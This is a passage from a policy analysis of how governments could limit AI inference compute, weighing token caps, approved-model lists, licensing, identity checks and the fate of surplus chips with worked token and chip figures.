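| Serving only approved models | None | Much | Some | Some | Some |
| Banning or licensing training on outputs | None | Much | Much | Much | Little |
| Token cap per task | Much | Little | None | None | Some |
| Token cap per customer | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Approval for bulk jobs with no outside user | None | Some | Much | Little | Little |
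| Identity checks on large customers | None | None | Little | Some | Little |
| Licences for AI research use | None | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Safety tests at the largest budget on sale | Some | None | None | None | Little |

### Serving only approved models

This limit would allow a data centre to run only models on a list agreed by the governments. Inspectors would enforce it by recomputing outputs. It would hinder reinforcement learning most, because each updated version of the model would need approval before it could generate the next batch of rollouts. A student model, or a model trained on a stored corpus, would also need approval before deployment. But an approved model could still write a training corpus or reason for as long as its operator liked.

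Limiting inference to approved models would burden organisations that adapt models to their own needs. If a hospital fine-tuned an open model on its own records, the resulting model would not be on any approved list. Unless the approving body had a quick procedure for small changes, the hospital would have to make do with an approved model and longer instructions.

The evidence that inspectors could enforce such a list is fairly good, though it comes from prototypes. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty tools for governing inference, Ansari (2026) expects hardware that certifies which model is running to be ready for commercial services in two to three years. Google and Amazon already sell some of the secure hardware, but Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer such certificates with ordinary requests to their models.

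### Banning or licensing training on outputs

The officials who approve training runs would have to enforce this limit, because a chip does the same work to generate an answer whether or not somebody later trains a model on that answer. Under the MIRI draft, these officials would already have access to the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP.

A literal ban on training with model outputs would go too far. Rollouts are a model's own outputs, so the ban would end reinforcement learning, including the kind developers use to make models safer. It would also stop companies from making small, cheap copies of their own large models. Ordinary web pages contain unlabelled text from models, so no developer could be sure of complying. A licence that specifies the teacher model, the amount of text and the purpose seems more workable.

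There is little evidence on how well either would work. If Anthropic's allegations are right, other companies collected millions of exchanges even though it hadn't given permission. Distillation runs as small as s1's would be far below the size at which the MIRI draft would have inspectors look at the data. Caparelli Piochi, who proposes several rules for run-time compute, says these rules don't cover distillation and suggests that developers disclose where their training data came from.

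### Which tokens should a cap count?

Providers could enforce a token cap through their billing systems, but the regulator would first have to decide which tokens count. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds c tokens, the model has processed about c × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n steps. At 2,000 tokens per step, a 100-step conversation contains only 200,000 tokens, but the model processes 10.1 million. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports the same quadratic growth in real agent software.

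Providers avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing the results for text the model has already read. In the workloads that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* examined, up to 99% of the input came from the cache. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains that Anthropic charges separately for new input, output, cache writes and cache reads.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one developer at the electronics company Pegatron for two 28-day periods, first with Claude and then with GLM, an open model. In the first period, Claude read 15.31 billion tokens, 99.3% of them from the cache, and wrote 20.2 million. The table compares this with the 8.3-trillion-token corpus from the earlier worked case, ignoring the prompts needed to write that corpus.

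| What the cap counts | The developer's use in 28 days | Corpus, in multiples of that use |
|---|---|---|
| Every token read or written | 15.3 billion | 540 |
| New input and written tokens | About 127 million | 65,000 |
| Written tokens only | 20.2 million | 411,000 |

If the cap counts every token, 540 busy programmers look like an operation generating a corpus. Counting only the tokens the model writes is a much better measure, because a corpus consists of those tokens.

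The same problem affects cost estimates. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* prices the 60.2 trillion tokens that Meta's employees used in 30 days at $900 million. At $0.57 per million tokens, the average price with caching that Peng and colleagues report, the same tokens would cost about $34 million.

### Can a cap separate a corpus from a heavy customer?

Agents doing scientific work, like those doing programming, use far more input tokens than output tokens. In *NatureBench* (2026), agents tried to match results published in *Nature* and related journals. An average attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 used 24.25 million input tokens and 179,300 output tokens, and cost $21.65. In *MemoSync* (2026), a study of programmers working with a coding agent, participants who used a standard automatic memory averaged 24 million tokens over four sessions, about 272,000 of them output.

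Meta shows roughly how many tokens the largest customers use. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Meta employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, including about 280 billion by one person. It doesn't report how many of these tokens the models generated, so the table applies the output shares from Pegatron (0.13%) and *MemoSync* (1.1%).

| Work | Tokens written |
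|---|---|
| One Pegatron developer, 28 days | 20 million |
| A laboratory making 10,000 *NatureBench* attempts in a month | 1.8 billion |
| DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples | 4.3 billion |
| Meta's employees, 30 days | 80 billion to 680 billion |
| The corpus | 8.3 trillion |

A cap of 10 billion written tokens a month would accommodate the laboratory or almost 500 of the developers, while writing the corpus would take 69 years. So a cap can make writing the corpus impractical without restricting even a very heavy individual user. But Meta would need at least eight times that much. A cap of one trillion would accommodate Meta, but writing the corpus would then take a little over eight months instead of 19 days, or less than three months if only a third of it had to be synthetic.

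At the level of the largest companies, a cap mainly delays capability gains. It barely limits distillation, because a customer under the lower cap could still obtain as much text as DeepSeek's whole set of examples in about two weeks.

A cap on customers would also miss the provider itself, which is the most likely to generate a corpus. At Claude Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million output tokens, the corpus would cost about $208 million, compared with $10 million to $12 million on the provider's own chips. The rule would have to cover the provider's own use as well as its customers'.

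Any fixed cap would soon be outdated. Google's customers sent its models about 10 billion tokens a minute through its API in late 2025, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reports that this had reached 32 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Regulators would face pressure to raise the cap, as the US government did with its supercomputer thresholds, and each increase would shorten the time needed to write a corpus.

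The ratio of tokens read to tokens written may be a better warning sign than volume. The Pegatron developer's agent read about 760 tokens for every token it wrote, and the *NatureBench* agents read 135. A model that rewrites web pages reads about one, but so does a translation service. A regulator could therefore use the ratio to decide which customers to ask about their work, but not to prove what the work was.

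A cap per task would instead limit longer reasoning. When AISI raised the budget on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the tasks that the best models could usually complete rose from about 2 hours to about 14. A cap at 2.5 million would undo much of that gain, but if it counted tokens again each time the model reread them, it would also stop the average *NatureBench* attempt about a tenth of the way through. Counting only the tokens the model writes would avoid stopping that attempt, but the limit on hacking would then have to be recalculated from tests that record written tokens separately. The cap would also restrict companies that look for weaknesses in their own networks in the same way as attackers.

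### Rollouts and research agents under the same cap

DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during its reinforcement learning. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, it wrote about 53 billion tokens in just over eight days, which is more than the lower cap allows but far less than the higher one.

Training on agent tasks would look even more like ordinary business use. If each of the 5.3 million attempts resembled one *MemoSync* session, with 6 million tokens in total and 68,000 written, the run would use 32 trillion tokens, about half of Meta's monthly total. It would write 360 billion of them, a proportion similar to an ordinary coding agent's. Any cap that stopped the run would also stop a large software company, so the approved-model rule is much better suited to limiting rollouts.

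Research agents are even harder to separate by volume, because each one uses so few tokens. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes six runs in which agents improved algorithms by writing and testing code. Together, the runs used about 186 million tokens, of which 13 million were new. (The paper attributes these totals to one run, but its weighted token counts add up only if they cover all six.) Each run therefore used about 31 million tokens, so the Pegatron developer's usage for the month would be enough for nearly 500 such runs.

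Cached text made up 94.1% of the agents' input. Most of the tokens also came from the cache in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), where agents searched for models that people and other AI systems could interpret more easily. These research agents show the same pattern as coding agents because they are coding agents.

Each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents could spend $3,000 on the model. At Pegatron's average price, that would buy 5.3 billion tokens, as many as the developer uses in ten days. A cap low enough to stop such an agent could therefore also stop a single busy programmer.

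### What company budgets show about the cost of caps

Many companies already cap their employees' use of AI, mostly in dollars. A dollar cap deals with the counting problem quite well, because cached tokens are cheap and written tokens are expensive. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found monthly limits ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars per person. Uber set its limit at $1,500 after spending its annual budget for coding agents in four months, and it considers requests for more case by case. The Pegatron developer, whose use cost about $8,700 in 28 days, would have reached Uber's limit in five days.

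A spending cap severely restricts a few people but doesn't affect the typical user, since most employees don't come close to their limits. At an aerospace company with a limit of $250, some heavy users reached it in four days. The same company switched off Claude Opus 4.8, and a travel technology company made a cheaper Claude model the default.

Those few may be getting the most from the technology. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive, according to Fortune (2026). That is one executive's impression, and other heavy use at Meta was wasteful. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their ranking. A government cap that allowed exceptions on request, as Uber's does, would do less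 harm to productive heavy users, but officials would have to judge which requests were worthwhile.

### Approval for bulk jobs with no outside user

A regulator could exempt customer services and require approval for any large job whose output stays inside the company. If the threshold were 100 billion generated tokens, the corpus and the reinforcement-learning run on agent tasks would need approval. FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues' open dataset of 486 billion tokens, would also need it. DeepSeek's distillation examples and a single research agent would not.

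Of the limits on volume, this one fits synthetic data best, and it would not affect most of the public. A national regulator could enforce it with providers' usage records. Providers already treat some bulk work separately. Ansari notes that Anthropic and OpenAI set specific limits for batch jobs, in which customers submit many requests at once and wait for the results.

The main difficulty is that large companies do a lot of ordinary work for themselves. Google's internal developer tools process over three trillion tokens a day. If the tools write 1% of these, they pass 100 billion written tokens in under four days. Google would need a standing approval for programming, and the regulator would have to check that Google used it for nothing else. No government has tried this limit, so the case for it is based on arithmetic so far.

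### Identity checks and research licences

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud companies make similar checks when they supply computing for advanced AI development. Ansari points out that these checks are easier for training, where a few customers book large jobs, than for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests.

The number of very large customers is manageable, though. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and that more than 2,000 enterprises had used over 100 billion. But these totals are a poor guide to a customer's size. The Pegatron developer was using tokens at a rate of 200 billion a year, so a team of five such developers could reach a trillion in a year if the count included cached text.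 A threshold that counted only the tokens the model writes would catch fewer small teams.

Identity checks would mainly help against distillation by outsiders, since a provider could refuse a known competitor or ask why it wanted millions of answers. They would not stop a company from distilling its own model. Customers would have to hand over more personal or commercial information, and a small company might wait days for access that a large one already had. The four providers in the survey already authenticate accounts and keep records of requests, and Anthropic sometimes asks for identity documents, but Ansari says this falls short of the checks banks make.

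Licensing AI research would limit the use of research agents directly. A national body could license laboratories, and providers would let only those laboratories use agents for AI research. Google already requires customers to give explicit consent before using certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, so controlling access to a whole model is feasible.

Controlling one kind of work on a model that everybody uses would be much harder. One tool in the survey would classify requests by which of a model's experts they activate. It might separate programming from recalling facts, but AI research is mostly programming. Ansari gives no evidence that the tool could distinguish an experiment on language models from any other code. A broad licence requirement would also apply to a university that trains a small network to read X-rays, and to safety researchers like Chen and colleagues.

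### Safety tests at the largest budget on sale

Developers often test a model for dangerous abilities with a smaller token budget than customers can buy. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set, run the dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. AI safety institutes could add the tests to their procedures, and the EU could put all three requirements into annexes to its code of practice for general-purpose models. When a provider doesn't control the infrastructure, as with open models, the developer would publish the information with the model instead.

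The AISI results support testing at large budgets, because tests at small budgets would have missed much of what the models could do. But the proposed declaration covers the budget for a single call to the model, and an agent can make hundreds of calls. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that tests of single calls miss what agents do. Declaring the budget for a whole task would be more useful.

This would probably burden users the least of the seven limits. Running AISI's 289 hacking and software tasks at 50 million tokens each would take about 14.5 billion tokens. That would cost roughly $8,000 at Pegatron's average price, or about $72,000 if every token were billed at the full $5 per million that Anthropic charges for new input. Some customers would wait longer for a new model, and a provider might stop offering its largest token budget if the results were bad. The tests don't limit reasoning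 themselves, so their benefit depends on what governments do with the results.

### How ready are the tools?

Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty tools as "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology. The table shows the closest tool for each limit and how well it would work against a government that runs its own AI services and doesn't cooperate. The survey includes no tool for policing what people train on.

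| Limit | Closest tool | Readiness | Against an uncooperative government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved models | Hardware certificates for the running model | 2 to 3 years | Partial |
| Token caps and bulk approval | Token accounting | Now | Inadequate |
| Token caps and bulk approval | Rate limits | Now | Partial |
| Identity checks | Account identity and request records | Now | Inadequate |
| Research licences | Access control | Now | Inadequate |
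| Research licences | Classification of requests | 2 to 3 years | Inadequate |
| Tests at the largest budget | Developers' own test reports | Now | Inadequate |
| Tests at the largest budget | Test results with cryptographic proof | 5 to 10 years | Not rated separately |

A second person rated seven of the twenty tools for readiness, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two. The ratings are still one researcher's judgement, and they rely on providers' documentation, which can make a tool look more complete than it is. Token accounting, for instance, varies between services. *MemoSync* could not count tokens written to the cache because DeepSeek doesn't report them, and *NatureBench* had to estimate several models' output token counts from the length of their text.

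No tool is rated adequate against an uncooperative government, because most depend on an honest operator. The partial rating for rate limits looks generous, since a government that owns the service also sets its limits. This weakness matters a great deal for an agreement between the United States and China, because each government wants protection from the other. These tools could help a government control its own companies, but inspectors would need independent measurements at the data centres to check the government itself.

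### Too intrusive, or unavoidable?

One objection to all these limits is that they move regulation from a few developers to millions of users. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules based on large training runs let governments concentrate on well-resourced companies and leave users alone, and wants new rules to keep that advantage. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and says it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow as much monitoring as enforcement needs. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and lets some customers opt out of storage altogether. It would have to end both practices for inspectors to examine a year of records.

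This objection is much stronger against research licences and caps per task than against requirements for approved models or safety tests, which regulate providers. Requiring approval for bulk jobs falls in between, because it concerns companies' internal work but doesn't have to involve reading anyone's conversations.

The opposing view is that limits on training alone stop working once models can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts that this will happen between 2028 and 2033, and think AIs could then produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. They want an agreement in force before such models exist. In a poster, Caparelli Piochi goes further, arguing that the way developers deploy models has already made rules based on training outdated, and noting that the inference compute agents use can far exceed a model's training budget.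 That can be true of a whole service but not of a typical task, since even a task of 50 million tokens uses a tiny fraction of the compute in a training run at the MIRI limit.

The argument about research automation is better, at least where a rule permits small training runs that agents could learn to use more efficiently. But regulators could barely distinguish research agents from programmers using the token figures. A government that feared automated research could avoid monitoring individual users by leaving the models best able to do that research off the approved list. Those models are also the best at ordinary programming, so users would lose a great deal. Huang and colleagues estimate that programming accounts for over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recurring revenue.

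## How does the number of chips kept in use change the risk?

A government that can't easily control what people do with inference chips could instead limit how many are running. If large training runs stopped, the chips that developers had used for research and training would become a surplus. The surplus's effect on the five routes depends on its size and on whether the chips stay switched on.

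### How many chips there are, and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most of the paper's estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

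By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12 to 16 million were probably running, because installation takes time. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a figure of 17.1 million for early 2026 from Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would take the stock from about 12 million in mid-2025 to about 31 million in mid-2026.

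The best breakdown by user is for December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of a running stock of 16 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. If half of the five developers' chips served customers, that would be about 3 million, or 19% of the running stock.

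The other 10 million or so did many kinds of work, including running smaller companies' language models, image generation and social media recommendation systems. No public figure shows how much of this work was inference. If all of it was, about 80% of the running stock served users and the surplus would be 3 million, rising to 13 million if none of it was.

Developers already use some of the surplus for inference. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that developers' research computing includes generating synthetic data as well as experiments and final training runs. A strict inference-only rule would still allow synthetic data generation.

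ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it finds that Chinese companies need only about 431,000 for inference and 128,000 for training. The total assumes that only 20% of the fleet is in use at any moment, so it would double if the true figure were 10%. But a separate count of chip supplies gave nearly the same total. If both are right, much of China's stock may already be surplus.

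### What each route gains from more chips

The table applies the earlier rate of 500 tokens per second per chip to three fleets: all the world's running chips, a tenth of them, and the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. No single operator controls all the world's chips, so the first column is an upper limit.

| Job | 16 million chips | 1.6 million chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
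| Write the 8.3-trillion-token corpus | 17 minutes | 2.9 hours | 33 years |
| Write 53 billion tokens of rollouts, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed | 7 seconds | 1 minute | 77 days |
| Write DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of distillation examples | Half a second | 5 seconds | 6 days |
| Run tasks that take 50 million tokens each | 14 million a day | 1.4 million a day | 14 a day |

Synthetic data output is proportional to the number of chips an operator keeps, but it starts so high that even a drastic cut leaves plenty of capacity. To make generating the corpus take a year, governments would have to leave an operator with only about 530 chips. Distillation needs so little text that fleet size hardly matters.

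Rollouts also speed up in proportion to the number of chips, but only up to a point, because each turn has to wait for the previous turn and for its own longest answer. If every turn includes one answer of 32,768 tokens, written at 100 tokens per second, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 650 turns take at least two and a half days on any number of chips. Beyond that point, more chips only make it possible to train more models at once or try more answers per turn. Under a strict rule, the model stays frozen, so extra chips only produce more answers from it.

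When chips are used for longer reasoning, having more of them mainly increases the number of tasks an operator can attempt. An operator that lost nine-tenths of its chips could keep the full token budget for each task and attempt a tenth as many, or attempt as many as before with a tenth of the tokens for each. Based on the trend in AISI's hacking tests, cutting the budget from 50 million to 5 million tokens per task would reduce the length of the tasks that the best models can usually complete from about 14 hours to about 3.

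Research agents need more capacity per token than a corpus does, because they work with long texts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At each step the rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters once for all its users, but it has to read every user's stored text separately. That is about 0.28 gigabytes per user for a text of 8,000 tokens and about 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 real tests and then applied it to all the Blackwell chips of this type sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's stock:

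| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second by all these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

These totals equal 60 to 2,500 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, so the 500 assumed above is reasonable for a corpus but too high for agents working with long texts. Even so, at Epoch AI's minimum speed of 35 tokens per second per user, 500 million tokens per second would let about 14 million agents write at once. A tenth of the chips would support 1.4 million, almost 50 times the number Anthropic says were working at once on its main internal platform in August.

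How much those agents achieve depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiments, which is unsettled. Suppose agents have multiplied research labour by 100 while compute for experiments has stayed fixed. Removing nine-tenths of the agents would cut research effort from about 35 times its original level to about 5 times if labour is a good substitute, but only from 2.0 times to 1.8 times if it is a poor one.

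### A fleet cut to a tenth

A tenth of the running stock is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025 to serve about a billion users and do all its research. Cutting the stock to that level would therefore be severe for the public but would leave enough chips for a very large research programme.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less computing try to compensate by using their chips more efficiently. They are an imperfect guide to what would happen if everyone had fewer chips, because they may also be learning from richer companies' models.

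The effect of the cut would also depend on which chips remained in use. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, while inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's newer index of inference capacity accounts for both. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, says that one GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, can do as much agent work as eight H200s. In mid-2026, the Blackwell family supplied half of the world's arithmetic capacity but 73% of its capacity for running agents.

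Keeping a tenth of the arithmetic capacity would leave governments with almost 15% of the agent capacity if they kept only Blackwell chips, and about 5% if they kept only the other chips. The index is calculated from chip specifications, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted speed. But a threefold difference is large enough that an agreement to reduce inference should specify which chips to remove, as well as how many H100-equivalents.

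Any cut would also be temporary unless governments limited chip production. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s, more than the whole reduced fleet.

### Destroying, storing or running the surplus

Suppose governments keep 1.6 million chips for customers and have to decide what to do with the other 14.4 million. The last row of the table gives the shortest time a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, could take if the agreement collapsed. This is the time if the chips reach 40% of their peak speed and can all work on one run. A run spread across scattered data centres would take longer.

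| | Destroy | Store switched off | Run for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | A tenth as many long tasks | Same as destruction | Ten times as many long tasks |
| Rollouts | Enough for many runs | Same as destruction | Ten times as many |
| Synthetic data | A large corpus in hours | Same as destruction | A large corpus in minutes |
| Distillation | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Hardly affected |
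| Research agents | A tenth as many | Same as destruction | Ten times as many |
| 10²⁷ FLOP of training after a collapse | 18 days | 2 days, plus time to reinstall the chips | 2 days |

While an agreement lasts, storage therefore limits the five routes as much as destruction does. It is also easier to inspect than inference, because officials only need to confirm that the chips are still there and switched off. If the agreement fails, however, stored chips can be put back into use. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, so storing chips away from their data centres might give other governments that much warning. If the surplus chips are kept running instead, there is no such delay, and by then the operator may also have stored corpora and better algorithms to use in the first run.

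Destroying only the surplus chips would still allow a quick return to large-scale training, because the calculation shows that the kept tenth could finish the run in 18 days. To stretch the run to ten years, governments would have to leave only about 8,000 chips. The usual argument for destruction, that it makes a sudden return much slower, therefore works for dismantling nearly all the chips and the factories that could replace them. Doing so would also end most of today's AI services. Destruction could also make hidden chips more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 would be less than 1% of a fleet of 16 million, but it could give its owner a decisive lead if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

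Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to keep the chips in monitored use instead, mainly to preserve services that are already safe. They also suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join the agreement, which would be impossible if the infrastructure were gone. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant controls on the chips could allow more uses with fewer inspections. They accept that their plan would still impose costs on industry and financial markets.

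Plan A includes a compromise between running and storing the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes software that would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips in the plan's licensed data centres at any time. Until it is ready, governments would rely on cruder switches. If the switch worked, governments could run the surplus chips and still turn them off at the first sign of trouble, but this wouldn't remove the text or discoveries the chips had already produced. The post's guess is that the plan's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while computing gets about 30% cheaper each year.

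### What users would lose

Replacing the 14.4 million surplus chips would cost $450 billion at the MIRI draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. That is probably too high, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024. Renting out the surplus at that price would bring in about $246 billion a year. Storing the chips would mean giving up the rent but keeping the hardware, which would lose value as better chips appeared.

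Much of the direct loss would fall on a few companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Governments would have few owners to compensate, but those owners would be well placed to resist. The wider loss would be harder to repay. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

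Users would immediately notice if only a tenth of the chips stayed in use. The five leading developers probably needed about 3 million H100-equivalents to serve their customers at the end of 2025, nearly twice what would remain for all users.

A smaller cut could soon have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold. If customers needed 3 million of 16 million chips when an agreement began and demand kept growing at that rate, they would need all 16 million within about nine months. If the fleet kept growing too, the surplus would last about a year and a half.

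That comparison may exaggerate the coming shortage. Token totals include cached text and small models that need little computing, and demand might grow more slowly once models stopped improving. But signs of scarcity appeared in 2026 even without an agreement. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30%, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that developers saw rate limits as evidence of a shortage.

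A shortage would make misusing the chips more expensive, because every token written for a corpus could otherwise be sold to a customer. But it would be a weak safeguard. Writing the corpus over a month would take only 0.4% of the reduced fleet's capacity, and even if the price of computing rose tenfold, the corpus would cost $100 million to $120 million, which a large developer could easily afford.
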